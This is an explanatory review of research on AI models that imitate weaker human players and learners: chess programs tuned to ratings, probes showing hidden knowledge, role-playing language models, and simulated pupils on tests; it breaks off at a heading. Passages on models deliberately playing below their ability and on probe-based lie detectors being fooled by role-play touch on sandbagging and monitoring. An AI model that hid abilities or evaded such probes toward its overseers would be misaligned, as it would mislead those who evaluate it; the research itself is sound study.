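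Maia's accuracy ranged from 46%, when the 1900 network predicted 1100-rated players, to almost 53%. Each network was most accurate near the rating it had trained on and less accurate further away, which means it had learned something specific to that level. A self-taught engine weakened by stopping its training early did not show this pattern. One half-trained version of Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, predicted 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

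Adding search to Maia made its predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Search makes engines strong by finding the reply that makes a tempting move fail. A weak player often misses that reply, so a program that accounts for it rejects the move the player is about to make.

The networks trained on 1100- and 1900-rated players predicted the same move in 65% of positions. Much of chess consists of moves that players at both levels would make, such as recapturing a piece. A program can therefore match a weak player fairly often and still miss the moves that make that player weak. Maia predicted *blunders* (moves that cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points) better than Leela did, but less well than it predicted good moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had to train separate networks to predict only whether a player was about to blunder. The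 best of these was right 71.7% of the time on a test set in which half the moves were blunders, and the move-predicting networks did far worse.

Maia's nine networks are independent, so their predictions can be inconsistent from one rating level to the next. In the same position, they might predict the right move at 1300, a terrible one at 1400 and the right one again at 1500, which is not how people improve. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the nine with a single network that receives both players' ratings as input. The ratings change how much weight the network gives to different features of the position, but it may still detect features that a low-rated player would miss.

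Maia-2 was much more consistent across ratings. In 27% of positions, the probability it gave to the correct move rose at every step up in rating, compared with 1% for the original networks. Changing the player's own rating altered its predicted move in up to 22% of positions, compared with up to 6% for the opponent's rating.

The new model correctly predicted 53.3% of players' moves, averaged over three skill groups, almost two percentage points more than any single Maia network. For players rated up to 1600, it was only 0.2 points better than the network trained on 1100-rated players, so the improvement was mainly for players rated above 1600.

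### Searching for as long as a person would think

Predicting moves on a test set does not show how strong a program is in whole games. A program has good *skill calibration* if its real playing strength is close to the level it is set to. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* by letting people play against a program they built, called Allie.

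Allie treats a game as a language model treats a text, with moves in place of words. It learned from 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes in total. Before the first move it reads the two players' ratings. A separate symbol for every possible rating would have had too few games to learn from, so there are only two, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000. Allie mixes them to represent anything in between. For a rating of k, the mixture is

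e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500.

Allie represents a 1200-rated player as a mixture of 72% weak and 28% strong. Neighbouring ratings get almost the same mixture, so games at one level also help Allie learn the next.

At each turn, Allie predicts the human's move, how many seconds the human will take over it, and who will win. It tries out c · t continuations (rounded down), where t is the predicted thinking time and c is a constant that makes the average 50. If people averaged five seconds a move, c would be 10, so Allie would try 10 continuations for a one-second recapture and 200 for a 20-second decision.

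Search made Maia's predictions worse, but Allie's were about as accurate with search (55.9%) as without it (55.7%). One reason may be that Allie's search penalizes departures from the moves its network predicts a human would make. Search did improve Allie's predictions for players rated 2300 and above.

In the trial, four versions of Allie and the original Maia played 7,483 games against 2,412 players on Lichess. The Maia network was chosen to suit the opponent's rating. Zhang and colleagues sorted opponents into groups 200 rating points wide. For each group, they calculated the rating that the program's results corresponded to and compared it with the players' average rating.

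| System | Mean error (Elo) | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, moves drawn at random from its predictions | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie set to 2500, always the likeliest move | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, same amount of search every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
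| Allie, search follows thinking time | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

When Allie scaled its search with thinking time, its mean error was 49 Elo points, which gives the stronger side an expected score of about 57%. Its largest error was 95 points, which gives about 63%. Most players would hardly notice the mean gap, and games at the largest gap would still be competitive.

However, most of the improvement was against strong players. Against opponents rated 2500, Allie performed at 2136 without search and 2528 with search matched to thinking time. Against opponents rated 1100, it was already close without search, at 1134, and search moved it further away, to 1196. This is probably the source of the largest error, 95 points.

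The difference at the lowest ratings could be partly luck. If the games were evenly divided among five systems and eight rating groups, each result would be based on about 190 games and have a standard error of around 25 points. Even a perfectly calibrated program would then show an average error of about 20 points by chance. Still, there is no sign that search helps a program imitate weak players, and it would be surprising if it did.

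Allie also resigns in much the same positions as humans do. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human had resigned, and in 0.1% of those where the human had not. After the games, 28.9% of Allie's opponents strongly agreed that it was humanlike, compared with 24.8% of Maia's. All of them knew that they were playing a program. Blunders late in the game were among the most frequent complaints, although Allie's predictions were most accurate in that phase. Both can be true because one absurd move can decide a game while barely changing the average accuracy over a hundred moves.

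### Why weak players are harder to predict

The most accurate predictor of human moves is Maia-3, introduced in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). Its network processes the board as 64 squares and adapts to how the pieces move. *Chessformer* compared programs on the same 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games.

| Program | Parameters | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
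| Maia, nearest of nine networks | 92 million in all | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

After six years of work, the best program still mispredicts more than four in ten human moves, and it is least accurate for weak players. Accuracy levels off at around 50% for low and intermediate ratings.

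Monroe and colleagues think this is close to the limit. Suppose that in some position half of all 1100-rated players capture a pawn, 30% retreat a bishop and 20% castle. A program that had these exact proportions and always predicted the capture would still be wrong half the time, because the board doesn't show which move a particular player will make. The same player might choose a different move the next time.

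Strong players agree with each other more than weak players do, but finding the reasons for their moves takes calculation, which a larger network can do better. Making Maia-3 larger therefore improved its predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones. Zhang and colleagues had already found that doubling Allie's size raised its overall accuracy by only 0.3 points.

More information about the player helps models predict weaker players' moves. When the smallest Maia-3 model was also given the seven previous positions, its accuracy at predicting moves rose from 54.0% to 55.4%, with the largest gains at low ratings. Earlier moves may reveal a player's plan or weakness. Giving the model 31 previous positions instead of seven did not improve accuracy further.

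Monroe and colleagues inferred the ceiling from where their models stopped improving, and did not measure how often players repeat their own choices. A better idea could still raise the ceiling a little. A program with 50% accuracy can still be a good imitator, though. If it gives the three moves in the example probabilities of 50, 30 and 20%, and picks at random in those proportions, it plays each one as often as the group does.

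### Why the likeliest move is too good

Move-matching accuracy counts only the single move that a program considers most likely. In the example, a program that always captures the pawn matches 50% of players. One that picks at random in the right proportions matches only

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38%.

So the program that never retreats or castles scores higher on this measure, even though half the players do one or the other. If capturing the pawn is also the best move, that program never errs in this position, while half the players it imitates do.

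The same thing happens when people vote. Let three players each have a 60% chance of finding the better of two moves, and let their errors be independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%.

The majority vote is right more often than any single voter, and with thousands of voters it would almost always be right. A network trained on many people's games learns roughly how such a vote would go in each position. If it always plays the most likely move, it follows the majority and leaves out mistakes that only a minority make.

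A program that always picks the move weak players are most likely to make avoids their mistakes only when those mistakes vary. If 60% of the players fall into the same trap, the program falls into it every time. It is therefore too strong in positions where their errors differ and too weak where most of them make the same one. Over a whole game it will usually play better than they do, provided that the typical weak player finds a decent move in most positions.

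*Transcendence* (2024) demonstrated the effect in chess. The researchers trained language models on human games, in some cases only games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then lowered the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likelier choices. At temperature τ, the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the example's 50, 30 and 20% unchanged, 0.5 turns them into about 66, 24 and 11%, and a temperature near zero leaves only the pawn capture. According to Zhang and colleagues, a low temperature can make a model play at a higher level than the games it learned from.

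The Lichess trial suggests the same. Against 1100-rated players, Maia, which is designed to play the move it considers most likely, performed at 1251. Allie performed at 1134 when it chose moves at random according to its predicted probabilities. This is not a clean comparison, because the two programs differ in other ways. The most popular move among 1100-rated players is a little better than the move a typical one of them makes, which might also help to explain why each of Maia's networks was usually most accurate at predicting players one rating band above its own.

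Against 2500-rated players, neither way of choosing moves made Allie strong enough. Even when set to 2500 and always playing its likeliest move, Allie performed at only 2260. The network presumably makes mistakes in positions that a grandmaster would work out by calculation, and choosing the likeliest move cannot correct them.

### Strength, moves and individuals

A program can match a target's strength without matching its moves, as handicapped Stockfish does. It can also predict many of a player's moves and still play worse than that player. Frisoni and colleagues took a small language model trained on ordinary Lichess games and further trained a separate copy on the games of each of ten grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. The copies predicted a respectable 48% of their own grandmaster's moves on average. But they scored only 58 to 66% against Stockfish at its lowest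 skill level, which the real grandmasters would presumably beat nearly every time.

Part of the problem was illegal moves, which occurred in 13 to 22% of the games and each lost the copy the game. But when Frisoni and colleagues blocked illegal moves for five of the best copies, the scores rose only to between 76 and 79%. A copy that matches half of a grandmaster's moves can still play worse than the grandmaster if its other moves include blunders.

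Imitating one particular person is harder than imitating a rating group. Before the extra training, the small model predicted 46.3% of the grandmasters' moves on average. Training on a player's own games raised this to 48.3%, but copies trained on the other nine grandmasters' games reached 46.6% on the same games. Training on the player's own games therefore added about 1.7 percentage points over training on other grandmasters' games.

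Individual habits are certainly present in the moves, since earlier work that Monroe and colleagues cite reliably identified players from just a few games. Recognising a player is easier than predicting their next move, because a program can combine many faint preferences across several games. Prediction also takes data, and the grandmasters in Frisoni and colleagues' study each had between about 1,200 and 11,000 games available. For players with only a few recorded games, Monroe and colleagues point to Maia4All, which starts from prototype players and adjusts them to the individual.

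## Does a chess model set to a low rating know less, or use less of what it knows?

When set to a beginner's rating, Maia-2 misses threats that it responds to when set to an expert's, even though the network and the board are the same. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tests two explanations. In both, a fact is *encoded* if an observer can read it from the network's internal state, and *used* if it affects the choice of move. The first explanation is that the network doesn't encode the threat at the low setting. The second is that it encodes the threat at every setting but uses it less at the low one. Both predict the same blunder, so the moves alone cannot show which is correct.

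### Choosing the positions

Jiao and colleagues ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at all 11 rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, always giving both players the same rating. In 2.28 million positions, the model preferred a wrong move at the lowest settings, switched to the best move at some higher setting, and preferred it at every setting above that. Jiao and colleagues kept the 1,147,280 of these positions in which the move at the lowest setting was a blunder.

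They also wrote rules for 172 chess concepts, each a yes-or-no fact that a program can compute from the current board. Of these, 128 concern a single square, such as whether the opponent has a piece on e5 with more attackers than defenders. Others cover forks, open files, exposed kings and pins (pieces that cannot move without exposing their own king). In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rated move dealt with at least one such fact that the low-rated move did not, so the concepts are relevant to the blunders.

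### Reading a network's internal state

As Maia-2 processes a board, each stage produces a list of 1,024 numbers, its internal state at that point. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tests whether a piece of information can be read from those numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. With z for the state, w for the weights and b for a constant, the estimated probability that a concept is present is

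p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b)).

Researchers fit the probe's weights on positions where they know the answer, then test it on new ones. Because the probe can only compute a weighted sum, its success suggests that the network has already computed the fact.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model on 16 million written-out chess games without giving it the board or the rules. Probes of the model's internal state correctly identified what was on each square 99.6% of the time. Probes of the same network with random weights were correct 74.7% of the time, probably in large part because at least half the squares are always empty. Training accounts for the difference of about 25 points.

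Jiao and colleagues trained a separate probe for every concept at every rating setting, using equal numbers of positions with and without the concept so that guessing would score 50%. The probes averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first of the two stages in which the rating takes effect, and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 11 settings was only 0.57 percentage points. If the low settings had removed information about these concepts, accuracy should have fallen there.

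But each setting had its own probe, so the network might have stored the facts differently at each one. To check this, Jiao and colleagues applied each probe, without retraining it, to states from the other settings. Average accuracy was still about 95.5%. Probes trained at the top setting scored about 93% at the bottom one, and probes trained at the bottom scored about 94.5% at the top. The network therefore stores the facts in nearly the same way at every setting, with small differences that grow as the ratings move apart.

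### Recovering the best move

Jiao and colleagues next tested whether the low-rated states contain enough information to support a better move. They froze the whole network except its final layer, which turns the 1,024 numbers into a score for each possible move and holds 8.2% of the parameters. For each of 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, they retrained a copy of this layer to give the best move at every rating setting.

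Jiao and colleagues also tried *feature steering*, which changes the model's internal state while it is running. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to rewrite an internal state as a combination of features, only a few of them active at once. Theirs had 16,384 features, and they found the ones most closely associated with each concept. They multiplied up to 20 of these by a factor between 2 and 20, converted the result back into an internal state, and let Maia-2 choose its move. The table gives the share of new positions in which the model chose the best move.

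| Rating setting | Unchanged model | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The unchanged model scores 14.4% in the lowest band instead of zero because the band combines two settings. The test positions were chosen because the model gets them wrong at the lower setting, but it can still get them right at the higher one.

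Retraining the final layer nearly removed the gap between weak and strong settings. Everything before that layer stayed frozen, so the new layer received the same internal states and could only weigh them differently. Jiao and colleagues also trained the layer only on states from the highest setting, so that it could not have learned a special correction for the low-rated states. This version still found the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band. In every band, it was at most 2.9 points behind the layer trained on all settings.

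From the second band upwards, layers trained for one concept did worse on average than the original layer in positions chosen for another concept. The training had therefore probably not just improved the model's play in general, since that should have helped in those positions too.

Random features served as a control for steering, because any large disturbance might have stopped the model from making its usual blunder. Amplifying them added only two points in the lowest band, compared with 28 for the concept features. Steering could also have worked by supplying facts that the state lacked. The original probes became only 0.86 points more accurate after steering, a small gain but only just inside the one-point margin that Jiao and colleagues had set for calling accuracy before and after steering equivalent.

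Karvonen had already found something similar in a model that was never given ratings. Probes of its internal state classified White as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Karvonen subtracted the average state in weak players' games from the average in strong players' games to get a "skill vector". In games that began with 20 random moves, adding this vector raised the model's win rate against the weakest level of Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the model predicts weak moves after a random opening because the opening resembles weak play. In ordinary games, subtracting the vector cut the win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%.

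### How far the evidence goes

The conclusion is limited to positions that Maia-2 can solve. Tang and colleagues found that in about 22% of positions, the model's prediction changes from a wrong move to the best one as the rating rises, and stays there. Jiao and colleagues studied the subset of these positions where the model's initial prediction is a blunder. Maia-2 may well lack the knowledge in positions where it never finds the best move.

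Maia-2's design also made it unlikely that the model would know fewer simple facts at a low rating. The network analyses the board before the rating has any effect, so its state up to that point is the same at every rating. The two later stages add to this state without replacing it, so a fact that is readable before the rating comes in will usually still be readable afterwards, unless something cancels it out.

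For more complex judgments, the model does seem to encode less at low settings. In 2024, Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, meaning which side is better and by how much. That evaluation was easier to read at high ratings than at low ones. Facts close to the rules, such as whether a player can capture the queen, were about equally readable at all ratings. The 172 concepts in the newer study are mostly of this simpler kind, and none requires looking several moves ahead. Jiao and colleagues name planning and long-term judgment as the next things to test, and these are presumably also where beginners and experts differ most.

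The recovery experiments also gave the model some help. Jiao and colleagues trained the new layers on the best moves, and for each concept they used only positions where the best move dealt with that concept. A layer trained on positions with a badly defended piece on e5 could therefore improve just by learning to favor captures on e5. Such a habit would also explain why the layers did so badly on other concepts' positions. It can't explain all of the improvement, because the layer still has to pick the exact move, but the 82.8% partly reflects information from the researchers about what to look for. They gave similar help in steering by choosing which features to amplify. In the same way, a player who finds the right move once a coach says "look at your knight" evidently understood the threat but didn't notice it unaided.

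A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) demonstrates this with an artificial task in which two hidden coordinates determine a network's input. A probe could recover both coordinates almost perfectly even from a network with random weights, once the network had about 100 units. But the coordinates explained only about 20% of the variation in the random network's state, compared with over 99% in a suitably trained one. Jiao and colleagues do not report probe scores for an untrained Maia-2. A low rating might also leave a concept readable but make it a smaller part of the model's state, so that it influences the move less. It would then be hard to distinguish encoding less from using less, and this would help explain why amplifying the concept's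 features helps.

The better explanation for these blunders is still that Maia-2 uses less of what it knows. A final layer trained only on high-rated states found the best move from most of the low-rated states, which would hardly be possible if the low setting had erased the information needed to find it. Jiao and colleagues do not say that this is the only way Maia-2 adapts to a rating.

### The same moves with different knowledge

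An imitation can therefore match a weak player's moves without matching the knowledge behind them. Maia-2's hidden knowledge doesn't show in its moves, so someone watching the game would not notice it, whereas Zhang's role-playing models make the opposite error and reveal hidden facts in a character's speech.

It is harder to say whether the model's knowledge differs from a weak player's, because nobody has probed the players. Some of them probably know what a fork is but fail to look for one. A model that encodes the threat but doesn't act on it might be a fairly realistic simulation of these players. Others have never learned the idea. Both kinds of player may make the same move, but a hint is enough only for those who already know what a fork is, and the others need a lesson. A simulated pupil built like Maia-2 would resemble a player who knows the idea even when it was meant to simulate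 one who doesn't.

### Language models in the role of someone who knows less

Language models may well work differently from Maia-2, and Jiao and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Maia-2 receives the rating only after it has analysed the board, whereas a language model usually reads its role before the question, so the role can affect everything it computes about the question.

Language models often encode knowledge that doesn't appear in their output, even when they aren't playing a role. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases where a model failed to produce the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet ranked it above every wrong answer when it was included among the candidates.

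The most direct experiment on novice roles is small. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, gave a one-billion-parameter model roles such as good student and dumb student, and asked it about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. They then copied parts of its internal activity from one role into another to see which parts affected its answers. Early layers turned the word describing the role into a richer representation, which attention layers in the middle of the network used to shift the answer. But unflattering roles lowered the probability of the right answer by only about 0.3 percentage points compared with flattering ones, so there was hardly any weaker behaviour to explain.

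Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied models playing people from the past, such as Darwin in 1882, who could not have known about DNA. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, then used them to score claims that the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an ether. On their scale, 0 is the model's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Further training of Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character made it a convincing Darwin but raised the score of these claims by only 0.05. Prompting the model to play the character also changed little internally.

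The model's retained knowledge affected its answers in conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues had the trained model assert one of its character's false beliefs and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It stood by the belief 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements that the character would also have accepted. It often backed down while still speaking in character, although the real Darwin, for example, would presumably not have given up his belief in the ether so easily.

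These results depend on probes that can detect something other than truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B roles such as a medieval physician or a flat-earther, and placed both a true and a false answer after the same instructions. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, where chance is 0.5. A probe trained on plain factual statements, much like the one Sturgeon and colleagues used, scored only 0.607. Many probes responded to whether an answer followed instructions, and a model told to play a flat-earther follows its instructions when it says the Earth is flat.

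Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe that also learned from examples where following the instructions meant giving a false answer, and it scored 0.976. So the probe could still read the model's ordinary view of the facts while the model played someone who rejected them. This supports the main conclusion of Sturgeon and colleagues, though perhaps not the exact size of the shifts they measured. Their own probe failed in the middle layers of Llama when they presented statements in chat format, but at the deeper layer they relied on most, it ranked true statements above false ones 92% of the time.

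These tests used short exchanges. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed longer conversations to a model, including one in which the AI ends up describing itself as a god. The model's internal representation of which answers are true could change dramatically as a conversation went on, though it stayed roughly stable for general questions.

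More intensive training can also change what a model encodes. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a short description of each character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted the description, and then trained it further on the character's reflections about itself. After this training, Llama defended its character's false beliefs 62.3% of the time, and the score for those beliefs rose by 0.124, more than twice the shift from the lighter training. Llama also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

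## Can a language model take a test as a child or a beginner would?

Tests are a good way to check a simulated beginner, because real beginners can answer the same questions. Researchers have not always made that comparison. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites a review of simulated learners from 2010 to 2019 that found almost half the studies offered no formal validation. The first studies of language models playing children compared them with published descriptions of child development rather than with children who had done the same tasks. These studies reached more optimistic conclusions than later work did.

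### The first simulated children

*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) told Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model, to choose between two slot machines as someone aged 2, 4, 7, 13 or 20 would. The model had ten turns to find out which machine paid more. Older characters won more and explored less, and both trends match research on real children. In another task, ChatGPT described 196 makes of car in the voices of people of different ages, and an image-recognition program matched photographs to the descriptions. It was right about 4% of the time with the two-year-old's descriptions and 54.9% of the time with the 20-year-old's.

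So giving a model a persona can make it do worse, and a younger persona lowers its performance more. But no children played the slot machines, so we can't tell from the study whether the model did as badly as a child of that age would. Salewski and colleagues also acknowledge that models may not represent children's language faithfully.

In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent, and gave them false-belief tasks. In one task, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer. Real three-year-olds often say that Maxi will look in the drawer. Older simulated children generally gave longer and more accurate answers than younger ones, and Milička and colleagues concluded that the models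 could hide abilities that their characters lacked.

GPT-4, however, usually got the Maxi task right even when it was playing a one-year-old. One simulated one-year-old replied, "Cup-cup! Choco!", which is plausible baby talk but also the correct answer. In another conversation, the model first explained how children come to understand other people's beliefs, and then played a two-year-old who answered "Cupboard!" It added that a two-year-old may not yet grasp that Maxi doesn't know about the move, which implies that the child should have said "drawer". The model could explain the theory and imitate a young child's speech, but it still gave an adult's answer, much as Zhang's models could state what a character had heard and then fail to use it.

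The best prompt depended on the model. GPT-3.5-turbo did well when it first read roughly 100 remarks from a real conversation with a child of the right age, even though the transcript never stated the age. With the same transcripts, GPT-4 tended to be too accurate, and it did better when it first explained the theory.

The problem is clearer in later models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, cite one study in which OpenAI's o1 got 99.0% of questions right whatever persona it was given, and another in which strong models scored at the 95th to 99th percentile of American pupils on national tests. One remedy is to ask the model to predict a pupil's answer instead of playing the pupil. A prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) told the model to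 decide first whether an average pupil in a given grade would get the question right and, if not, to give that pupil's most likely wrong answer. Even so, Education Week (2025) reported that none of the models matched real pupils in grades 4, 8 or 12, and that the simulated pupils "fail in different ways than humans".

### A reading test with 2,359 pupils

Balog and Bakken had 71,789 answers from 2,359 pupils in 80 Norwegian classes, in grades 4 to 6. The answers were to 750 questions on 156 short texts. In a 45-minute session, the pupils chose texts that interested them and answered questions about each. All but 44 of the questions were multiple choice or true-or-false. In those 44, a pupil had to tick every correct box and no wrong one.

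Balog and Bakken split the classes into two halves. One half, with 1,198 pupils and an average score of 68.7%, was the target. The other half showed how closely one group of real children matches another. Each model played a typical fifth-grader and, for each pupil in the target half, answered the same questions as the pupil. GPT-5.4 got 97.4% right and Gemini-3.7-Flash 98.5%. Writing the instructions in Norwegian instead of English lowered scores by only 0.3 points for the two models they tried it on.

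The measure by which random guessing came closer to the pupils than any prompted model is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Imagine a pile of test papers, half from real pupils and half from simulated ones. Someone draws a paper and sees only the score. The divergence measures how much, on average, that score reveals about which group the paper came from. If P and Q are the shares of real and simulated pupils with each score, and M is the average of the two, it is

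JSD = ½ Σ P · log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q · log₂(Q / M).

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no score in common. If half the real pupils scored 60% and half scored 100%, while every simulated pupil scored 100%, it would be 0.31.

Guessing came out ahead even though its average score of 37.8% was slightly further from the pupils' average (31 points below) than Gemini-3.7-Flash's was (30 points above). It did so because guessers' scores are more spread out. Each pupil answered about 30 questions, so luck alone gives guessers' scores a standard deviation of nearly nine points, compared with about two for a simulator that is right 98.5% of the time. Lucky guessers therefore score the same as some of the weaker readers, while Gemini's simulated pupils cluster near the top and match only the few children who got almost everything right.

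The prompt caused part of this bunching because it specified a typical fifth-grader every time, while the real pupils came from three grades and differed in ability. But the prompt doesn't explain the averages, since a typical pupil misses about three questions in ten.

### Answering from a few remembered facts

The remedy is the two-step reader, which answers from notes instead of the text. In one version, the model reads the text and writes down at most four facts before it sees any question. In the other, it sees the question first and writes down at most two facts that seem relevant. Balog and Bakken took these limits from research on how much people can hold in mind at once and did not tune them to the pupils' scores.

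The table gives the range across the six models. A question's difficulty here is the share of pupils who got it right, and the last column gives the correlation between the questions' difficulty for simulated pupils and for real ones.

| Method | Gap from pupils' average score (points) | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Correlation with real difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 27 to 30 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.24 to 0.33 |
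| Four facts, noted before the question | 3 to 13 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Two facts, noted after the question | 23 to 28 | 0.42 to 0.67 | 0.29 to 0.46 |
| Random guessing | 31 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| The other half of the real pupils | 3 | 0.006 | 0.90 |

The four-fact version made the scores far more realistic, but with every model it was worse than random guessing at matching which questions the children found hard. The two-fact version was better at this, though its simulated pupils still scored at least 23 points too high. It beat guessing with four of the six models, and its correlation was never more than 0.05 higher. The squared correlation, which gives the share of variation accounted for, is about 21% for the best simulator, 17% for guessing and 80% for the other half of the pupils.

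Guessing probably correlates with difficulty because of the format of the questions. A guesser gets half the true-or-false questions right but rarely ticks exactly the right set of boxes, and the children also found the tick-box questions much harder than the rest. Some of the models' agreement with the children probably also comes from the question format.

Balog and Bakken also took the answers of two prompted models and randomly changed correct ones to wrong ones until the average score matched the pupils'. The divergence was then about 0.10 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.09 for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, almost the same as with the four-fact reader. A realistic spread of scores is therefore weak evidence that a simulator reads like a child, since adding errors at random produces nearly the same spread.

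Random damage can't make the hard questions harder than the easy ones, though. When Balog and Bakken ranked the questions by difficulty, the correlation with the children's ranking was only 0.07 and 0.09 for the two damaged models. The four-fact reader raised both correlations to 0.30, so it does add some information about difficulty, but guessing reached 0.32.

Another experiment suggests why the gain is so small. Balog and Bakken had the model write down 12 facts, and keeping four at random worked about as well as letting the model choose the four most important. Removing information lowers the scores, and it matters little which of the important facts are removed. The simulated reader presumably misses a question mostly because the relevant fact is not in its notes, while a child may have the fact but misread it, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or lose interest halfway down the page.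 Balog and Bakken accept that their evidence supports only the claim that less information gives a closer match, not that the program reads or remembers as a child does.

The method looks better on the 82 questions, only 11% of the test, that asked pupils to connect several parts of the text or judge it as a whole. With the reader limited to two facts, the correlation with real difficulty rose to 0.56 and 0.59 for the same two models. Such a reader should struggle when an answer needs three facts, and children may struggle with these questions for a similar reason.

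For one model, adding a short instruction to the prompt worked about as well as the two-step reader. Balog and Bakken told both models to play a below-average reader who gets 65 to 70% of questions right and makes realistic mistakes on the harder ones. Llama still scored almost as highly as before. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite came within seven points of the pupils' average, and its ranking of the questions correlated with theirs at 0.32, slightly better than with either version of the two-step reader. However, this method requires knowing the pupils' score in advance.

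### Telling the model what the pupil cannot do

A prompt that says "fifth-grader" leaves the model to work out what a fifth-grader lacks. Zhou and colleagues instead specified in the prompt which of five skills each simulated pupil had and which the pupil lacked. They used a 15-question test on subtracting fractions that 536 middle-school pupils had taken. Experts had already divided the test into the five skills, such as simplifying a fraction or borrowing from a whole number. This is a simple case of what Yuan and colleagues recommend, which is to define explicitly what a simulated learner can draw on.

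Five skills allow 32 combinations. In one version of the experiment, a coin flip decided whether a simulated pupil had each skill. In another, the combinations appeared in the proportions that Zhou and colleagues had estimated from real pupils' answers. When Gemini 3.0 Flash, in its reasoning mode, was given no list of skills, its difficulty ranking correlated with the real one at 0.24. The correlation was 0.86 when skills were assigned by coin flip and 0.90 when they followed the estimated proportions.

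The coin-flip result is more surprising because that version used no data about the pupils. If each pupil has a one-half chance of having each skill, then half the pupils can answer a question that needs one skill, but only one in eight can answer a question that needs three. The order of difficulty therefore depends largely on how many skills each question needs. The model still has to work out which skills those are and fail when one is missing, and it mostly did. For all eight model configurations, the simulated pupils' average scores across the 32 skill combinations correlated at 0.92 to 0.98 with the scores expected of real pupils with the same skills.

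The lists also produced more varied pupils. Without them, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different patterns of right and wrong answers across 536 simulated pupils, and 64% of its pupils got everything right. With skills assigned by coin flip, it gave 133 patterns, compared with 267 among the real pupils.

This is much better than anything in the Norwegian study, but the task was easier in several ways. Subtracting fractions divides neatly into skills, and it is hard to see how to make an equivalent list for understanding a story. The test is also small, and researchers have worked with these answers since 1990, so the models may have read analyses of them in training. Zhou and colleagues marked answers only as right or wrong, so their results don't show whether a simulated pupil who cannot borrow makes the mistakes a real pupil would. The jump from 0.24 was also large partly because the starting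 point was poor. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rates already ranked the questions well without any list of skills, with a correlation of 0.82, and adding skills assigned by coin flip raised this only to 0.83.

More capable models generally did better here, the reverse of the Norwegian result. A simulator needs every skill its profile allows. Qwen 3.5 27B performed only at about the level of an average pupil when told that it had every skill, so it could not simulate a good one. A capable model can also score too high. On a 15-point scale, DeepSeek V3.2 in its reasoning mode scored 2.8 points higher than real pupils with the same skills would, which suggests that it sometimes used skills its profile ruled out.

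### Changing the model instead of the prompt

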